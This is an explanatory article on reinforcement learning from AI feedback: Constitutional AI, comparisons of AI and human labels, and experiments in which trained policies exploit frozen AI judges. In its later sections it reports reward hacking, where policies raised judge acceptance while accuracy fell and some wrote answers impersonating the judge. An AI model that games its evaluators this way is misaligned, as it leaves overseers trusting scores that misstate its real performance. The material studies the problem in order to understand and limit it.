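# How reinforcement learning from AI feedback can go out of control, and what formal guarantees would require

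## How AI feedback trains a model, and what it means for the loop to go out of control

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model by having an AI system grade its answers and using the grades as the reward. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people do the grading. Developers use both methods after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, because a pretrained model writes fluently but follows instructions poorly. An AI judge makes grading cheap enough to do at very large scale. But the judge's grades determine what counts as a good answer, and they can be wrong. If a developer monitors only those grades, training can go wrong while the grades improve.

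### From a sampled answer to an update

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks actions. A language model's action is its answer. Given a prompt $x$, the policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$. Training shifts those probabilities in many small steps. At each step, the policy produces a few answers to a prompt, a scoring system gives each a numerical score, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

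How much training raises or lowers an answer's probability depends on how its score compares with the other answers' scores. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes two common algorithms. In one of them, Group Relative Policy Optimization, the optimiser subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four answers score 9, 5, 5 and 1. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation about 2.8, so the answers get weights of roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The update makes the top answer more likely and the bottom one less likely, while the middle two don't contribute to it. The calculation uses only the scores, so an answer's truth or usefulness affects training only if its score reflects it.

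For mathematics and code, the score can come from an answer key or a test suite. Most requests have neither, and for those RLHF uses human judgment. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a cycle of three steps. Developers collect people's evaluations of the model's answers, fit a second model, called the reward model, to imitate those evaluations, and then train the original model, called the policy, against the reward model. In practice, developers repeat the cycle, and each pass of generating, judging and updating is called a round.

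The evaluations are usually comparisons, since people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a perfect one. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, another answers Cyril Ramaphosa, and the label records only that the user preferred the second answer. The reward model converts such labels into scores by assuming that the probability of preferring one answer to another is $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the first answer's score minus the second's. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one score is 2 points higher, that answer is preferred about 88% of the time.

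The reward model is only an imitation, and it is least reliable on answers unlike those it learned from. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, typically a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. The quantity to maximise becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, measures in units called nats how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers, a policy that splits it 90 to 10 has moved 0.37 nats. Say the judge gives one answer 1 point and the other 0. With $\tau = 1$ the best policy under this objective picks the rewarded answer 73% of the time; with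 $\tau = 0.1$ it does so more than 99.99% of the time. Both figures stay the same if the rewarded answer happens to be the wrong one.

### Where the AI judge comes in

RLAIF changes the source of the verdicts and keeps the rest of the training process the same. It began with Constitutional AI, the first large training loop built on AI feedback. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, describe two versions. In the standard version, they gave a language model instructions, a text and two candidate answers, and read off the probabilities it assigned to replying "1" and "2". This yields a graded preference, such as 0.6 against 0.4. They repeated this for each pair with the order swapped and averaged the results, because language models can favour an answer because of its position. A reward model trained on these preferences then scores the policy's answers. The other version,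 direct RLAIF, has no reward model. The judge rates every answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the average rating, weighted by the probability that the judge gives to each number. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, call the policy the generator and the judge the evaluator.

The best-supported reason for the swap is cost. Lee and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, an AI preference label cost about 6 cents and a human one 67 cents. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) put a synthetic example of helpful conversation at about 1 cent and a human one at an estimated $1.30. For summaries, the synthetic price was closer to 2 cents. The two studies can't show how prices changed over time, because they measured different things. Banerjee and colleagues used open-weight models, and their synthetic price covers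 writing the conversation as well as judging it. Their human price comes from what an earlier project paid crowdworkers and covers only labour. Still, the gap in both studies is one or two orders of magnitude, so AI feedback would be cheaper even if the estimates were well off.

Volume is a related reason. A training run can produce far more text than any workforce could read, and Yang and colleagues point out that human evaluation becomes even more expensive as models write longer chains of reasoning and act over more steps.

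People also grade some tasks badly however much they are paid. Casper and colleagues count this among the fundamental limits of human feedback. A rater with full information and plenty of time can still miss the flaw in a difficult answer or mistake a confident answer for a correct one. An AI judge might do better, but this is a weaker argument for using one than cost is. People can spot-check labels that an AI produces to save money, but where they cannot grade the answers, they also struggle to grade the judge.

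### Frozen judges, updated judges and self-judging models

How the loop can fail depends a good deal on what happens to the judge while the policy trains.

A frozen judge gives the same answer the same score throughout training, which makes the loop comparatively easy to analyse. The judge can even be a copy of the policy's own starting checkpoint, as long as the copy stays fixed. But the policy keeps changing, so a reward model trained on the starting policy's answers goes stale, in Lee and colleagues' term, as the policy begins to write things the reward model has never seen. Direct RLAIF avoids this staleness because it has no reward model, but the underlying judge keeps whatever blind spots it had.

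Developers can also update the judge between rounds by refitting it to the latest policy's answers. The effect depends heavily on who labels those answers. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes an RLHF scheme that adds new human feedback along with the updated model's answers. Human feedback is an outside signal, meaning information that the loop does not produce itself. Answer keys and proof checkers also provide outside signals. If an AI system supplies the new labels, the judge is fitted to the policy's current style but gets no new information about what people want. Yang and colleagues warn that policies and evaluators may adapt to each other while performance under independent criteria stagnates or declines.

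In a self-judging loop, the policy and the judge are the same model. In the training method in *SIGMA* (2026), the model checks an answer against a list of criteria, using a separate call for each, and the reward is the share of criteria that pass. Each call sees the task and the answer but not the reasoning that led to the answer. These precautions keep one verdict from influencing another, but the same misconception can still appear in both the answer and the verdict because both come from the same parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek also used self-judging, in a model family whose larger member has 1.6 trillion parameters. For tasks that are hard to verify, the company replaced conventional reward models with a single network trained to both answer and judge, using only a small set of human annotations. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores highly robust,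 but this is its description of its own system.

### Exploitation, inherited error and drift

Calling any of this a failure requires a standard independent of the judge. That standard is the true objective, meaning what the designers want. Experimenters approximate it with an answer key, human raters, or a stronger grader they have reason to trust.

Judge exploitation occurs when the policy raises the judge's score without a matching gain on the true objective. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking when the score comes from a learned reward model, and their analysis explains why a judge that is accurate on average offers little protection. The judge's score can be written as true quality plus an error. Over a random sample of answers, the errors may be small and may cancel. But the optimiser moves towards high scores, and an answer can score high because it is good or because the judge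 overrates it. Suppose a judge gives 9 points to an odd style of answer that deserves 3. If only one answer in ten thousand has that style before training, the mistake barely affects the judge's measured accuracy. After training, the policy may write mostly in that style.

Inherited error needs no such search. The policy learns the judge's systematic mistakes from its feedback and repeats them on new inputs. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) writes the AI reward as $R_{\mathrm{AI}}(x) = R^*(x) + \delta(x)$, where $R^*$ is the true reward and $\delta$ is a fixed bias, for instance towards long or confident answers. Collecting more labels from the same judge averages out random noise but does not remove a fixed bias. Human raters have shared biases too (Casper and colleagues note that their mistakes can correlate), but they differ from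 one another in ways that repeated calls to one model may not.

The same $\delta$ can contribute to both failures, but they show up in different tests. Exploitation appears as a growing gap between the judge's score and an independent score as training continues. An inherited error appears when an examiner gives the trained policy new questions, without using the judge, and finds the judge's mistakes in the answers.

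Drift is movement away from the true objective that accumulates over rounds. A single round may do little harm. But if the policy picks up a slight preference for confident phrasing, and the next judge learns from that policy's answers, the next round starts with a judge that already favors it. Freezing the judge keeps the standard fixed, but the policy can still drift as it finds more of the judge's weaknesses.

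### How errors compound

A very simple model shows why the number of rounds matters. Let $e(t)$ be the policy's distance from the true objective after $t$ rounds, in arbitrary units, and suppose that

$$e(t+1) = a\,e(t) + b.$$

Here $a$ is the carry-over, the factor by which a round multiplies the error already present, and $b$ is the new error that each round adds. A loop that partly corrects old mistakes has $a$ below 1. A loop that amplifies them has $a$ above 1. Starting from $e = 0$ with $b = 1$:

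| Rounds | $a = 0.8$ | $a = 1.0$ | $a = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 10 | 15.9 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 20 | 57.3 |
| Eventually | 5 | no limit | no limit |

This is an illustration, not a law fitted to data. Real error has many dimensions, $a$ and $b$ would change from round to round, and we can't measure $e$ directly. Estimates of $e$ are also late and noisy, and proposals to treat training as a feedback control problem start from that difficulty. Two features of the table probably still apply to real loops. First, the errors after two rounds are 1.8 and 2.1, a difference that an ordinary evaluation could easily miss, even though one loop will level off and the other will not. Second, the loop that levels off still has an error, which settles at 5.

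The model also gives a rough idea of how much outside checking helps. If people find and remove a share $c$ of the error carried forward in each round, the carry-over falls to $a(1-c)$. For $a = 1.1$, any $c$ above one eleventh, about 9%, prevents runaway growth. But keeping the error small takes much more checking than keeping it finite. The error levels off at 100 when $c$ is 10%, and at about 4.3 when $c$ is 30%.

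### Stable and wrong

A loop that levels off approaches a fixed point, which is a state that another round leaves unchanged. In the column for $a = 0.8$ the fixed point is 5, since $0.8 \times 5 + 1 = 5$, and in general it is $b/(1-a)$ when $a$ is below 1. An update is a contraction if it shrinks the distance between any two states by at least some constant factor. With $a = 0.8$, two loops that start 10 units apart are 8 apart after one round and 6.4 after two. With $a = 1.1$, the gap grows by a tenth every round. Under mild conditions a contraction has exactly one fixed point, and the loop converges to it from any starting state.

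A stability guarantee is a proof that a loop stays near some state or converges to one. An alignment guarantee bounds the distance between the trained policy and the true objective. The two overlap in the recurrence because $e$ is defined as a distance from the true objective, so an upper bound on $e$ is already a kind of alignment guarantee. Proofs about training loops usually use the policy itself as the variable and show that distances between policies shrink. Such a proof need not include the true objective at all.

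Suppose a policy is trained on a single question, whether water boils at a higher temperature on a mountaintop than at sea level. The correct answer is no. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers "no", and suppose the judge marks "yes" as correct, so that each round of training halves $p$. A policy that starts at 0.8 goes to 0.4, then 0.2, then 0.1. Each round also halves the distance between any two values of $p$, so the update is a contraction, and its only fixed point is $p = 0$. The loop is stable, but it converges to a model that always gives the wrong answer. If the judge marked "no" as correct instead, the same proof would show convergence to $p = 1$. An alignment guarantee therefore needs an additional premise that ties the judge's verdicts to the facts about boiling water. That premise has to come from outside the loop, either as an assumption about the judge or as a check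 against a thermometer.

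## Constitutional AI, the first large training loop built on AI feedback

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, turned to AI feedback partly because human feedback had made an earlier assistant evasive. The assistant often refused to discuss controversial subjects, and after one objectionable question it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) attributed this to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasion when they graded the assistant's answers. The researchers wanted to train a model to refuse harmful requests and explain why, without using any human labels of harm. They wrote 16 short principles, called a constitution, and had a language model apply them.

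Bai and colleagues first tested whether a language model could pick the better answer in each of 438 pairs. They had written 217 of these pairs to be harder, because models already chose correctly in well over 90% of the older ones. Large models did much better when they wrote out their reasoning before choosing. Even so, the largest, with 52 billion parameters, still did slightly worse than a preference model (another name for a reward model) trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The researchers expected larger models to close the gap.

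### Critique, revision and imitation

The first stage starts with an assistant that Anthropic had trained on human feedback only to be helpful. Such a model tends to go along with harmful requests. In one example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app for it. A prewritten instruction then tells the model to identify what is harmful in its answer, and it replies that the break-in would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. Another instruction tells it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against the break-in. The researchers ran this cycle four times for each prompt, drawing a principle at random each time.

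They did this for 182,831 prompts. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of them while trying to provoke bad behaviour, and a language model generated the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model to imitate the revised answers. To keep it useful, they mixed in the helpful assistant's answers to 135,296 ordinary requests.

Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, although the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. For large models, skipping the critique and asking directly for a revision made no noticeable difference. The researchers kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. But if a critique can be wrong without spoiling the revision, it is weak evidence of why the revision was better than the original answer.

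### Turning AI verdicts into a reward

The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model from the first stage writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, one randomly chosen principle and the two answers, marked A and B. Under one principle, the better answer is the one that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The feedback model's probabilities for "A" and "B" become a graded preference label.

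Bai and colleagues fitted a preference model to 182,831 of these AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, then used its score as the reward. The method removed human labels of harm but kept most of the other human work. People supplied about 43% of the comparisons behind the reward. They also wrote the principles, in what the researchers call a fairly ad hoc way, and the worked examples that showed the feedback model how to label. The initial helpful assistant had learned from human labels too, and crowdworkers judged the final models.

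In these experiments the feedback model stayed fixed. Bai and colleagues suggested that developers could refresh the preference model with new AI labels as the policy changed, which would automate the whole process. They also warned that needing less human feedback makes it easier to deploy systems that people have not thoroughly tested or observed.

### What the crowdworkers preferred

Crowdworkers chatted with pairs of models and picked the better reply at each turn, making 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 model snapshots. Bai and colleagues converted these choices into Elo scores, chess ratings in which the difference between two scores predicts how often one side wins. The models trained with AI feedback were significantly more harmless than both the human-feedback models and the first-stage models, and they were also less harmful at a given level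 of helpfulness. They were almost never evasive. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, the resulting model was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

A second test used 64 hand-picked prompts and 256 answers to each. A language model trained on crowdworkers' ratings scored the answers for harm from 0 to 4. The policy trained only for helpfulness became more harmful during training. The policies trained with AI feedback became less harmful, as did Anthropic's policy trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

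The comparison with human feedback has a weakness, which Bai and colleagues acknowledge. They told the crowdworkers in the Elo test to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The older kind of model was trained on earlier labels from workers who had no such instruction and probably favoured evasion, so the test judged it by a standard it had not been trained to meet. The results are good evidence that written principles can steer a model, but they do not separate the effect of AI labels from the effect of better instructions.

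### Over-training and its remedies

With too much training, the models responded too harshly to harmful prompts or added stock phrases, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their answers. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model correctly said no and explained why racism is harmful, but then assured the user that they were valued and offered to listen. Bai and colleagues call this Goodharting, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. It is a case of judge exploitation. A likely explanation is that the preference model scored reassurance somewhat higher, so the policy learned to add it everywhere.

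The researchers tried several remedies. They rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory or exaggerated answers. They also spread the labelling over all 16 principles instead of using one, which made the preference model's scores more robust. Averaging can reduce the effect of one badly worded principle. But many of the principles were similar and the same feedback model applied them all, so a misconception in that model could affect every label.

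Softer labels also helped. When the feedback model did not write out its reasoning, using its graded probabilities as labels worked much better than using 0 or 1. When it did, it usually committed to one answer, so its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues therefore clamped these probabilities, replacing any value outside a chosen range with the nearest limit. A range of 20% to 80% helped slightly, and 40% to 60% helped more.

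We can work out the effect of clamping from the formulas for the preference model and the KL penalty. If the preference model exactly fits a label $p$, the score gap between the two answers is $z = \ln(p/(1-p))$. Under a KL penalty of strength $\tau$, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of choosing the preferred answer over the other by $e^{z/\tau}$.

| Label | Score gap | Odds multiplied by ($\tau = 1$) | Odds multiplied by ($\tau = 0.1$) |
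|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 99 | about $9 \times 10^{19}$ |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 4 | about 1 million |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 1.5 | about 58 |

Clamping greatly weakens the push towards the preferred answer but doesn't change which answer is preferred, so a mistaken preference stays mistaken at 60%. Limiting each label also doesn't limit the total reward. If the judge prefers answer A to B at 60% and B to C at 60%, the reward gap between A and C is already 0.81. The preference model also scores answers unlike any it was trained on, and the labels don't limit those scores at all.

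Bai and colleagues claim only that the remedies seemed, qualitatively, to improve the answers. They offer no theorem on how long training can continue before exploitation returns, though other researchers have measured how over-optimisation grows with distance from the starting model. The remedies also depended on people reading the answers and recognising the problem, because when a preference model rewards a stock phrase, people cannot see from its scores that the phrase has become a nuisance.

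### How AI labels compared with human labels

Bai and colleagues mixed human and AI labels, so their experiment could not show how well AI labels work alone. To test this, Lee and colleagues used the same datasets to train one set of reward models on human preferences and another on preferences from PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model. They trained the policies from the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small. Human evaluators then ranked the policies' answers to new prompts. The table gives the share of cases in which they preferred the first policy named. The starting model is the policy before reinforcement learning.

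| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback against starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between AI and human feedback in the table is statistically significant. On a third task, avoiding harmful replies, evaluators rated 88% of the AI-feedback policy's answers harmless, compared with 76% for human feedback and 64% for the starting model.

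The judge did not have to be larger than the policy. When the two were the same size, evaluators still preferred the trained summariser to the starting model 68% of the time. In helpful dialogue, Lee and colleagues used the same checkpoint as judge and initial policy, with direct ratings as the reward, and the trained policy won 66% of comparisons with its starting point. A model can therefore improve by training on its own judgments, at least over one training run. The experiment did not repeat the cycle with the improved model as the new judge, so it provides little evidence about drift.

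Training on either kind of feedback produced longer answers, which complicates these results because evaluators may favour an answer simply for being longer. After Lee and colleagues corrected for length, models trained on either kind still beat the starting model on one dataset, but showed no meaningful improvement over it on another.

Liu and colleagues separate how well AI labels match human judgment from how the labels' bias affects later learning. Equal win rates suggest a good match on average, but two policies can please evaluators equally often and still make different mistakes. Lee and colleagues found that adding AI labels to human ones gave no gain over human labels alone. Liu and colleagues point to newer work that combines many biased AI labels with a few high-quality human labels, which serve as the outside signal, and proves conditions under which human preferences can be recovered.

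### Whether the feedback deserves the credit

In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) questioned where the improvement came from. Developers of open models often trained a model first to imitate answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and then on preferences from the stronger GPT-4. The second step might help only because it uses a better teacher.

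To find out, Sharma and colleagues trained several open models on the same set of prompts. Some models imitated GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. Others imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then learned from GPT-4's preferences on the remaining 90%. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to 805 test instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. AI feedback could raise the win rate by more than 10 percentage points over imitating GPT-3.5 alone, but imitating GPT-4 worked as well as AI feedback or better for every base model. When GPT-4 also wrote the answers for the imitation step, the feedback step added little or nothing. The results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4.

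A simulation with 100 possible answers illustrates one reason. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile of quality and the student's around the 40th. Feedback on the student's answers can't reinforce excellent answers that the student never produces, so imitating the teacher works better. This is only a partial explanation, because in the language-model experiments one answer in each pair came from the teacher. The base model also mattered. Mistral 7B reached a 71.1% win rate when it learned from comparisons involving its own answers and 68.5% when the comparisons involved answers from Llama 7B, another open model. Llama 7B stayed below 48% with either set of comparisons.

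GPT-4 judged outputs both during training and in the final evaluation. This should have favoured AI feedback, which makes the negative result more convincing. But any exploitation of GPT-4's quirks would also have counted as progress, so measuring the true objective would require an independent evaluator.

The two studies are compatible. Lee and colleagues compared sources of feedback, whereas Sharma and colleagues compared feedback with imitation. Lee and colleagues' summariser was also first trained to imitate summaries written by Reddit users, and evaluators preferred the AI-feedback summaries to the Reddit users' summaries 79% of the time. The demonstrations therefore left plenty of room for improvement, and Sharma and colleagues found that feedback helps when this is the case. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so their percentages are not estimates for current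 systems.

### AI feedback in 2026

Anthropic has used Constitutional AI to train Claude models since 2023 and has changed the method considerably. The current document is Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026). According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, the earlier constitution was a list of standalone principles, while the new one gives reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes cases. Anthropic uses the new constitution at various stages of training and treats it as the final authority over Claude's other training and instructions.

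Claude models also use the constitution to generate relevant conversations, write suitable answers and rank possible answers. Anthropic says that all of this data can help train future versions of Claude. The rankings are the closest counterpart to the comparisons of 2022, but Anthropic does not say in its announcement whether they are used to train a preference model or in some other way. Nor does it give figures for how many rankings there are, how the work is divided between people and models, or how much of it is checked. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" among its text sources, without specifying whether the preferences came from people or models.

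AI systems have also helped write the standard. Anthropic credits several Claude models as contributors, alongside many people, on its web page for *Claude's Constitution*. It also consulted outside experts on the document, and it warns that Claude's behaviour may depart from the constitution. If one model's rankings help train its successor, and the successor then ranks answers for the next model, errors could pass from one generation to the next and cause drift, although this possibility is not evidence that drift has occurred.

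Elsewhere, AI feedback has spread from choosing between answers to grading them against rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria for a task, like the one in SIGMA's training method. For a contract summary, it might require the names of the parties and the termination date. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes rubric-based rewards as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without verifiable answers. DeepSeek uses its combined policy and judge for such tasks, but its account of its human annotations does not establish how often people check the grades during a run. These checks matter because a policy can learn to satisfy a rubric grader without doing the task well.

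## A frozen AI judge that the trained model learns to exploit

With a frozen judge, a rising score means the answers have changed, but not necessarily improved. School mathematics is a good test because an experimenter can hold back the answer key and later compare it with the judge's verdicts. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, ran this check on small language models. Wherever he logged the verdicts, the judges accepted more answers as training went on, while accuracy barely rose and often fell.

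### Training against a judge that has no answer key

Wang trained two policies from the Qwen2.5 family of open models, one with 0.5 billion parameters and one with 1.5 billion. Both first learned to imitate 2,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. He then tested them on 200 other problems, with each model always choosing the most probable next token (greedy decoding). The smaller policy got 33% right and the larger one 61%.

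Wang then trained the policy with reinforcement learning for 150 to 250 steps. The judge received a problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer, and had to reply "Yes" or "No" to whether the final answer was right. Wang converted the probabilities of the two replies into a reward between 0 and 1. He calibrated the reward on answers from before training, so that a reward of 0.8 initially meant the answer had roughly an 80% chance of being correct.

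Wang trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), using eight problems per step and eight answers per problem. GRPO weights each answer by comparing its score with the average for that problem's group of answers. If all eight answers are wrong, an answer key scores each 0, and the group has no effect on the update. But if a judge gives seven of them 0.3 and the eighth 0.9, the eighth gets a weight of about +2.6 and the others about −0.4, so the update makes that wrong answer more likely. Because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, the weights would be the same if the eighth answer had scored only 0.31. Wang used no KL penalty, so the objective did not penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point.

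In a control experiment, he replaced the judge's reward with the answer key and kept the rest of the recipe.

### More accepted answers, few more correct ones

Before training, Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of the policy's correct answers. The table shows how the greedy answers changed over 150 steps for some of his policy-judge pairs. The figures are averages over repeated runs.

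| Source of reward | Policy | Share accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B judge | 0.5B | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
| Qwen 7B judge | 1.5B | 0.66 → 0.78 | 0.61 → 0.61 |
| Qwen 3B judge | 0.5B | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.25 |
| Qwen 3B judge | 1.5B | 0.69 → 0.90 | 0.61 → 0.59 |
| OLMo-2 1B judge | 0.5B | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.02 |
| Answer key | 0.5B | – | 0.33 → 0.32 |
| Answer key | 1.5B | – | 0.61 → 0.65 |

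With the 3B judge and the smaller policy, acceptance rose from 0.57 to 0.91 during training while accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25. Subtracting accuracy from acceptance gives the minimum share of answers that were both accepted and wrong, which rose from 24% to 66%.

None of the 12 pairings gained more than 0.04 in average accuracy at any checkpoint. Training with the answer key instead of a judge served as a control. On a larger set of 500 problems, it raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy by 0.054 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096), so the training recipe could improve that policy, but the judges' rewards did not. The 0.5B policy gained 0.022 with the answer key, and the interval included zero, so the recipe may explain why that policy did not improve under a judge. The recipe is less likely to explain the steep falls in accuracy, which occurred under the weakest judges but not with the answer key.

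A developer with an answer key could still have misread these runs. During training, a policy samples its answers in proportion to their probabilities, and the accuracy of those samples rose in 11 of the 12 pairings. Wang checked four of the rising pairings at step 50. With the 3B judge, the larger policy's sampled accuracy on held-out problems had risen by 0.23, but its accuracy under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, had risen by only 0.035, within the margin of error. Training had mostly concentrated probability on answers the policy already gave under greedy decoding. The same thing happened early in training with the answer key, so this rise in accuracy is neither a sign of exploitation nor good evidence of new skill.

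### A wrong sum with a high score

In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The 1.5B policy worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge, the strongest of the Qwen judges, gave this answer a score of 0.82.

The plan and intermediate numbers are right, and the layout looks like that of a correct solution. To find the mistake, a judge has to redo the last addition, but Wang's judges had to give their verdict in a single token, with no room for working. The score of 0.82 also no longer had its original meaning, because Wang had calibrated it on the starting policy's answers and this answer came from step 57.

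He and an AI agent read 220 of the wrong answers that the judges had accepted. The agent classified the first error in each. In 127 it was a faulty plan, such as a missing step, in 54 an arithmetic slip, and in 28 a misread quantity. They found no magic phrases, and in nearly every pairing the accepted wrong answers were shorter than the rejected ones, so the policies weren't winning by writing more. Five of the 220 were actually correct answers that the automatic answer checker had misread. (Claude Opus 5.5 ran the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction. He reports checking all the numbers himself.)

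Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found the same pattern in a model that graded its own GSM8K answers, and tested a remedy. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 72% to about 1%. A judge whose answer is independent of the policy's provably can't accept wrong answers more often than it fails to solve those problems, because it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself. Telling a judge to recompute the solution was not enough, because the policy's answer still influenced the judge's. A panel of three judges from different model families also failed, unanimously accepting 55% of the wrong answers after training. Zhou's remedy needs a final answer that two solvers can compare, which an essay or a piece of advice doesn't have.

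### The judge's accuracy or its lead over the policy

Researchers disagree about what makes a judge exploitable. Some think it is the capability gap between policy and judge, so a judge that is good enough today becomes unsafe as the policy improves. Others think the judge's own accuracy matters most, so a sufficiently accurate judge might remain useful even for a stronger policy.

The gap account draws on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which reports that exploitation worsens when the judge is weaker than the policy. Before testing debate as a remedy, the researchers trained a policy comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The policy soon surpassed the judge in skill. The reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell. By 30% of the way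 through training, about 90% of the policy's answers contained text impersonating the judge or another participant. Exploitation came faster when the researchers disabled the judge's reasoning to weaken it. But weakening a judge both lowers its accuracy and widens the gap between it and the policy, so this result fits both accounts.

Wang tried to separate them by pairing different policies with different judges. He measured a judge's accuracy by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. He defined the judge's lead over the policy as

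$$\text{gap} = \operatorname{logit}(\text{AUC}) - \operatorname{logit}(\text{policy accuracy}), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

To measure exploitation, he used the false-positive rate (FPR), which is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. Judges start with different rates, so he rescaled it as

$$h = \frac{\mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_0}{1 - \mathrm{FPR}_0},$$

where $\mathrm{FPR}_0$ is the rate before training. An $h$ of 0 means no change, and an $h$ of 1 means that the judge accepts every wrong answer. With the 3B judge and the smaller policy, the rate went from about 0.27 to 0.86, which gives an $h$ of about 0.8. Wang recorded both the onset, when $h$ first stays above a threshold such as 0.3, and the plateau, the average $h$ over steps 101 to 150.

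| | 0.5B policy, 3B judge | 1.5B policy, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's AUC | 0.844 | 0.873 |
| Judge's lead over policy | 2.40 | 1.49 |
| Onset ($h \ge 0.3$) | step 17 | step 45 |
| KL divergence at onset | 5.0–7.3 nats | 13.5–15.8 nats |
| Plateau | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The 3B judge had the larger lead over its policy, so the gap account predicts that exploitation would start no earlier with that judge. But it started 2.6 times sooner and went twice as far. A second comparison of two pairings, also chosen in advance by Wang, gave a result in the same direction.

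Wang has KL figures for only two of the four runs with the 7B judge, but they show that the difference is not due only to how fast each policy was changing. At 5 nats, a typical whole answer from the policy has become about 150 times as likely as it was at the start, but for an answer of 125 tokens, that is an increase of only about 4% per token. Exploitation can therefore begin while the policy still writes much as it did before, which matters for any attempt to limit its distance from the starting model.

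Even so, 12 pairings are too few to settle the dispute. A judge's AUC had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the plateau, with an interval that excluded zero, so more accurate judges tended to be exploited less. The gap's correlation with the plateau was weaker, at −0.30, and its interval included zero. But to prefer one account, Wang would have to show that the two correlations differ, and the interval for their difference runs from −0.95 to 0.00. Neither AUC nor the gap had a correlation with onset that was distinguishable from zero.

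More runs of the same kind would help only a little, because Wang defines the gap so that, for any one policy, it equals the judge's rescaled AUC minus a constant. AUC and the gap therefore rank the judges for that policy in the same order. Only a comparison between policies can distinguish the accounts, and the experiment had just two policies. The pairings also share judges and policies, which makes the intervals too narrow, and each pairing had only two to four runs. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the judge was at least as large as the policy. The exception was a 0.6B judge that solved 58.5% of the problems, while the policy solved 61%, so the experiment barely tested the case that worried Kenton and colleagues.

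AUC also explains only part of the difference in plateaus between judges. Three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, had AUCs between 0.83 and 0.89 with the smaller policy, but their plateaus were 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

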